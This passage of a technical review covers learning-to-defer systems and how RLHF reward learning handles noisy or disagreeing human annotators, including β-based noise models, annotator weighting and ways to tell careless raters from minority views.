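| Dang and colleagues | Whether the chosen option was right, on every case | Simulated experts, and recorded human labels with added noise |
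| Montreuil and colleagues | The true outcome of every case, but the expert's answer only when the system buys it | Simulated sensors and weather-prediction models |
| Saketos and colleagues | The right answer on deferred cases only, after the queue | The datasets' answer keys |

None of these tests involved a person working with the system.

Mou and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current case and whether the expert was right the last time the system deferred. They trained it on simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators, then tested it by replaying the 200 answers each annotator had given. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

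Most of the gain came from what the network had already learned about when in a session each expert tended to get worse, rather than from feedback during the session. In simulations, removing all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered somewhat more when an expert got worse unexpectedly, raising accuracy by as much as 0.58 points. The training curves came from the same 200 answers as the replay, so the test can't show that an annotator would decline in the same way on another day.

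Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't notice when a tired expert has recovered, and suggest deferring occasionally to find out. They also warn that human oversight shrinks as the system takes over more cases, which is dangerous if the system itself is making mistakes. They recommend that experts always be able to override the system.

### The price of learning from scratch

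Dang and colleagues' algorithm scores each possible verdict and each available expert with a weighted sum of the case's features. It usually picks the option with the highest score, then adjusts the weights according to whether that option was right. Its regret, the total extra loss compared with the best fixed rule of the same form, is of order T^(2/3) after T cases. The average extra loss per case therefore shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

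Much of this regret comes from exploration. On case number t, the algorithm picks an option at random with probability 1/t^(1/3), capped at one half. That is 10% on the 1,000th case and 1% on the millionth. Over the first 1,000 cases, it makes about 148 random choices. With four possible verdicts and one reviewer, only about 30 of these go to the reviewer. The other 118 are random verdicts, and about 89 of them will be wrong. The algorithm needs these random verdicts because its feedback shows only whether the verdict it gave was right, not which verdict was right. A hospital could hardly accept these errors, and would need a version that explores only by asking the reviewer.

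Under a further condition, the regret falls to order √T, so halving the extra loss per case takes only four times as many cases. The condition is that, on every case, the best option has at least 1 − 1/√T of the total value of all the options, which is 99% for 10,000 cases. A verdict's value is its probability of being right, and an expert's value is 1 minus the expected loss from their mistakes and fees.

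This condition can't hold when a good reviewer is available. The verdicts' probabilities add up to 1, so a reviewer who is right 92% of the time and charges nothing brings the total to 1.92. Even if one verdict is certain, its share of that total is only 52%, and the reviewer's is 48%. The condition requires one verdict to be almost certain and every available expert to be almost worthless, so the faster rate doesn't apply when deferral is useful. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as a theoretical low-noise case and don't claim that their test data meet it.

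Their tests with human data used recorded labels for everyday pictures. They pooled the labels into three "experts" and added enough noise to lower each one's accuracy to about 44%. The algorithm was right on 65% of pictures, compared with 61% for a rule that picked an expert at random whenever the model was less than 50% confident. The experts didn't change during this test, so it is weak evidence of how well the algorithm would follow a real person whose accuracy drifts.

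### Correcting an answer instead of adopting it

An inaccurate person's errors can be easy to correct. Suppose a clinician estimates how many days patients will stay in hospital. Her estimates are two days too long on average and otherwise vary by about one day, so her mean squared error is 2² + 1² = 5. If the model's mean squared error is 3, an ordinary deferral system will never defer to her. Subtracting two days from each estimate would lower hers to 1, making her estimates much more accurate than the model's.

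Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues' method learns such corrections. Before requesting an expert's answer, it chooses a formula for adjusting that answer based on how far it turns out to be from the model's prediction. Early corrections are poor, so an expert who would be valuable later can seem not worth consulting at first. If the system stops asking her, it also stops learning how to correct her answers. To prevent this, the method allows for error from unfinished corrections and gives a bonus to experts whose value is still uncertain. Under the paper's assumptions, its regret is of order √T × log T.

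On one artificial and three weather datasets, the method's total costs were 2% to 7% lower than those of the best of seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. The method needs the true outcome every time, which is easy to get for tomorrow's temperature but often impossible for a diagnosis. It also assumes that asking for an answer doesn't change the answer or the outcome. That assumption could fail if, for example, a clinician learns that the system always subtracts two days from their estimates and starts adding two days to compensate.

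For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent is to combine the clinician's answer with the model's instead of choosing between them. If she is right 92% of the time, the model is 88% confident and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of such cases, and the shared verdict will be right 98.8% of the time. On the other 18%, her verdict will be right only 61% of the time. Following her on every case still gives 92% accuracy, so combining the answers doesn't reduce mistakes, but it does show which cases most need further tests.

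Combining input from the person and the model can improve accuracy when they have different information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which each has one of two clues, and either clue alone gives an accuracy of 50%. Any rule that chooses between the person and the model is also limited to 50%, but a predictor that uses both clues can be more accurate.

### When the reviewer has a queue

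Saketos and colleagues' system decides whether to accept a language model's answer or send the question to an expert, who may already have other questions waiting. It sorts the model's answers by confidence level and learns how accurate the model is at each level. The system learns nothing from the answers it accepts, because nobody checks them. If it overestimates the model's accuracy at some confidence level early on, it will accept every answer at that level and never correct the estimate.

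The algorithm avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy. In the main experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for an expert review, plus a penalty for waiting, so deferring to the expert was never worthwhile if the model's accuracy was above 69%. Suppose the model has been right on 18 of 20 reviewed answers at some confidence level. Over a planned run of 100,000 questions, the algorithm would treat its accuracy as only 34% and keep deferring unless the queue was too long. After 180 right answers out of 200, it would use 75% and start accepting the model's answers. A version that used the plain average sometimes stopped deferring too early and never recovered.

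These numbers measure the model's reliability because Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. A real reviewer makes mistakes, and the system would count them as the model's. If she is right on 92% of yes-or-no questions and the model on 88%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the model will appear right only 82% of the time. Even a perfect model would appear wrong on 8% of questions. The system would then send her more cases than it should, including some that she is more likely than the model to get wrong.

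## What counts as an error when people are asked for preferences?

The methods so far assume that every question has a right answer. Developers of language models also ask questions that may not have one, such as which of two replies to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts the annotators' choices. The developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

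Most of these systems treat the comparisons as if one person with a fixed level of noise had made them all. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that three papers on training language models made this assumption even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

Annotators disagree with each other about as often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more about law than about the arts. Annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. *SocialArena* (2026) offered four labels, and all three annotators chose the same one on 39% of items. By its published counts, two annotators agreed about 57% of the time, compared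 with 25% for random answers.

If every pair of research reports had a right answer, and the experts made independent mistakes at the same rate, 71.4% agreement would imply an error rate of about 17%. But experts who never made a mistake and simply wanted different things from a report could produce the same figure. (The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these labels. In fact, a model that always predicted the more popular choice could match an individual expert on up to 83% of pairs.)

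### A noise level instead of an error rate

People choose more consistently when one reply is much better than the other. The standard choice model is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(rA − rB))),

where rA and rB are the rewards of the two replies and β measures how consistently a person follows the reward. Someone with β = 0 picks at random, and someone with a very large β almost always picks the reply with the higher reward. With β = 1 for everyone, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The formula has the same form as GLAD, except that β now describes the person, and the reward difference replaces the item's easiness.

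The table shows how often a person picks the reply with the higher reward.

| Reward difference | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% | 99.8% |

A person's error rate therefore depends on how close the two replies are in quality. Someone with β = 1 picks the worse reply in 45% of very close pairs but in only 5% of pairs where one is clearly better.

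The designer can't infer β from one person's choices, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward difference. A β of 2 with a difference of 0.5 and a β of 1 with a difference of 1 both give a 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward option. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, however many pairs the person judges. This does no harm with one annotator, since the designer can set β to 1 and rescale the rewards to match.

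When several annotators share the same rewards, their relative β values can be learned. The log odds of choosing A, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal β times the reward difference. If one annotator picks A 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time, their log odds are 1 and 2, so the second annotator's β is twice the first's, whatever the reward difference is. Freedman and colleagues prove that β estimates from the same pair share one scale. They tested the calculation on two simulated teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to distinguish a teacher who guesses from a consistent one, but not to rank two fairly good teachers.

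Asking someone the same question dozens of times is impractical, so most systems estimate the rewards and everyone's β together from many different pairs. They still have to fix the scale. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) calculates β from information about the annotator, such as age, and fixes one part of that formula in advance. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) sets the largest β to 1 and allows negative values for people who consistently choose the worse option. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β then gives the same predictions, so the method needs reliable annotators to outnumber those who answer backwards.

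### When people want different things

If half of the annotators always prefer short replies and the other half always prefer detailed ones, their votes split evenly, and a shared reward model scores short and detailed replies equally even though every annotator cares about length. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes this as disagreement shrinking the reward gap. The method instead estimates an average reward and a spread for each reply. Comparisons alone can't determine both, since doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves the predicted votes unchanged. The method therefore adds two yes-or-no labels for each reply, one for whether its value is above a lower threshold and one for whether it is above a higher threshold.

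Vote shares also don't show how much people care. Suppose β is 1 for everyone. In one group, half of the annotators value A 4 points above B, and the other half value it 1 point below. In a second group, 86% value A 1 point above B, and 14% value it 10 points below. A gets about 63% of the votes in both groups, but the average person is better off with A by 1.5 points in the first and worse off by 0.5 points in the second. The share of votes can't distinguish the two groups, however many people vote.

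Sometimes no set of rewards fits the votes. If three people rank three replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studies this problem in reward models trained on pooled preferences.

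When people's rewards differ, a high β no longer shows that a person is reliable. Someone who cares intensely about a difference can make the same choices as someone who cares a little but answers very consistently.

### Choosing whom to ask

If people do share a reward, the most consistent person isn't always the best one to ask. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5. A teacher with β = 50 will pick A every time, which shows that A is better but not by how much. A teacher with β = 1 will pick A 62% of the time, and 100 independent answers from that teacher are enough to estimate the reward difference with a standard error of about 0.2. On yes-or-no questions of fact, by contrast, the person with the lower error rate is always more informative, as long as both are right more than half the time.

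*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to choose teachers. For each pair, the algorithm calculates how much each teacher's answer should improve its estimate of the rewards, then asks the most useful teacher. In the experiment, 21 simulated teachers with known β values from 0 to 4 compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. Over 100 questions, the algorithm learned the rewards more accurately than one that always asked the teacher with the highest β. It tended to ask consistent teachers first, to learn which features were good or bad, and noisier ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered.

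Freedman and colleagues made each question use up a turn. At each step, their system either recommends a conference whose papers a student should read or asks one of three simulated professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Across 20 versions of the task, a system that planned when and whom to ask earned more than systems that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did better than a version that couldn't choose the professor. But the fixed-period systems always asked the professor with β = 0.01. With the relevance scores in the paper's main example, that professor would pick the better kind of paper at most 52% of the time, so the comparison with the fixed-period systems probably exaggerates the benefit of planning.

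Both studies gave the algorithm the teachers' β values. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also assumes these values are known, but it lets them vary by topic, and its algorithm chooses the question and the teacher together.

### Reward models with a term for each annotator

More recent methods learn about annotators from their answers. Hosseini and colleagues jointly estimate a shared reward and each annotator's β. In their simulations, the method found the right direction for the rewards in about 99% of cases where reliable experts were the majority. It also produced better behaviour on four simulated control tasks than giving everyone equal weight. All the experts were simulated, including those who answered backwards.

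Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's procedure to MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons judged by 227 real annotators. Two ordinary annotators and two experts judged each pair, according to *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), which gives about 180 answers per person. Huang and colleagues scored each person by averaging their estimated accuracy over the three possible answers, A, B and a tie. The mean score was 65%, and most people scored between 50% and 80%. The very low scores came mainly from people with few answers.

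The method drops pairs that it infers to be ties, then gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree on them. The table shows how often the resulting versions of Llama-3-8B, a small language model, beat an older GPT-4 model on a set of difficult requests.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 43.7% |
| Dropping pairs on which annotators were least confident | 45.2% |
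| Weighting by agreement only | 42.5% |
| Inferring labels from annotators' reliability only | 45.4% |
| Both parts of the method | 46.6% |

With other training methods and models, the change ranged from a loss of about one percentage point to a gain of 20. The gains were largest where ordinary training had gone badly wrong.

It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from knowing who is reliable. A second dataset had no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first answer to a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The method still helped in most tests. Part of the benefit may therefore come from removing disputed pairs. On MultiPref, the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%.

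Annotators can also use a rating scale differently without disagreeing about which reply is better. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this by fitting two numbers for each person, one that multiplies the reward model's score and one that is added to it, and shrinking both towards the group average. On 1,394 people from PRISM, an international dataset of 0-to-100 ratings of AI replies, the correction reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3. Without shrinkage, the error fell to 23.7.

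The correction left the model's accuracy on pairs unchanged at 68.3%, as expected, because multiplying someone's scores by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which of two replies ranks higher. Much of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the reward scores, so it came mostly from learning how generous each person's ratings were.

### Is a dissenter unreliable?

Huang and colleagues describe the preference they infer as a statistical summary of diverse answers, not as the correct answer. But the language model trains on this summary as if it were correct, and answers from people who often disagree with it count for less. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement can reflect several valid views, and that combining answers into one target hides all but the selected view.

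Suppose two annotators, Dan and Ella, each disagree with the majority on 27.5% of pairs. Dan shares the majority's preferences but is careless. Ella is careful, but she belongs to a minority that prefers blunter replies, so her preference differs from the majority's on a quarter of the pairs. She picks the reply she didn't mean to on 5% of pairs.

| | Dan | Ella |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the majority overall | 27.5% | 27.5% |
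| Disagrees when bluntness isn't at stake | 27.5% | 5% |
| Disagrees when bluntness decides | 27.5% | 95% |
| Changes the answer when the pair comes up again | 40% | 9.5% |

A system that stores one error rate per person gives them the same voting weight, 0.97, while a majority member who slips on 5% of pairs gets 2.94. Ella loses two-thirds of her influence even on the pairs where she is as accurate as anyone. A method that allows negative β can do worse. If every pair were about bluntness, it would count Ella's votes in favour of the replies she dislikes.

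A system can also use these estimates to choose whom to ask. Freedman and colleagues warn that β may be correlated with education or cultural background, so a system that selects teachers by β could stop consulting some groups. They suggest checking the estimates for such bias and limiting how unevenly the system distributes its questions.

Keeping every dissenting answer also keeps Dan's mistakes, which aren't a minority view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no preference. One person in PRISM rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, another person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. People's ratings of two very similar items differed by at least 15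 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

### Evidence that separates error from difference

Repeating pairs, far enough apart that people forget their first answers, would quickly distinguish Dan from Ella. If each judged 20 pairs twice, and the system classified anyone with 16 or more matching answers as consistent, it would misclassify Dan about 5% of the time and Ella about 4%.

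Gold questions can also help if they use pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. Dan would get many of these wrong and Ella very few. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of an uncommitted annotator. In one, the annotator sometimes answers at random, which causes mistakes even on obvious pairs. In the other, the annotator has a low β, so most mistakes fall on close pairs.

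However, removing inconsistent people can change the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is not yet known whether such filtering produces better reward models.

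*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring people against both a shared truth and their own considered judgment. Its framework separates a person's stable interpretation of an item from the item's difficulty, the person's general tendency to make mistakes, and momentary lapses. The paper applies this framework to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

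An answer could therefore be wrong because it differed from the consensus, or because the person who gave it later rejected it:

| | Judged by the consensus | Judged by the person's own review |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of a typical annotator | 18% | 7% |
| Spread between annotators, in log odds | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Spread between items, in log odds | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Odds of an error on ambiguous items, compared with others | 9 times as high | 0.68 times as high |

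Judged by the consensus, errors depended mainly on the item. Judged by people's own reviews, they depended mainly on the person. An annotator one standard deviation better than typical would reject about 2% of their own answers, and one who was one standard deviation worse would reject about 21%. On ambiguous items, people departed from the consensus much more often but were less likely to reject their own answers, which is what genuine differences in interpretation would produce. (The ninefold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items.)

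They conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but another of their tests gives weaker support. It models whether each reviewer accepted each answer, and it favors individual truths if acceptance depends much more on the writer, or on the pairing of writer and reviewer, than on the item. The variance was 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairings and 0.94 for items. It was largest between reviewers, at 1.16, which could simply mean that some were stricter than others. Four annotators are also too few for precise estimates, and the task was about logic rather than preferences.

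Asking people to review their own choices can't reveal a mistaken belief, just as repeated cases couldn't reveal the clinician's mistaken guideline. Someone who prefers a reply because they wrongly believe its medical advice is correct may still prefer it when they review the choice two months later.

Consistency also can't show whether two people are answering the same question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking for this with interviews, or with statistical tests of whether groups interpret the same question differently. Clearer instructions may remove the disagreement if the annotators misunderstood the question. But if they understood it and want different things, the developers have to decide whose preferences the model should follow. *Reinforcement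 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists as possible targets the preferences of the average person, of a particular group or of each individual user, and a compromise designed to be robust.
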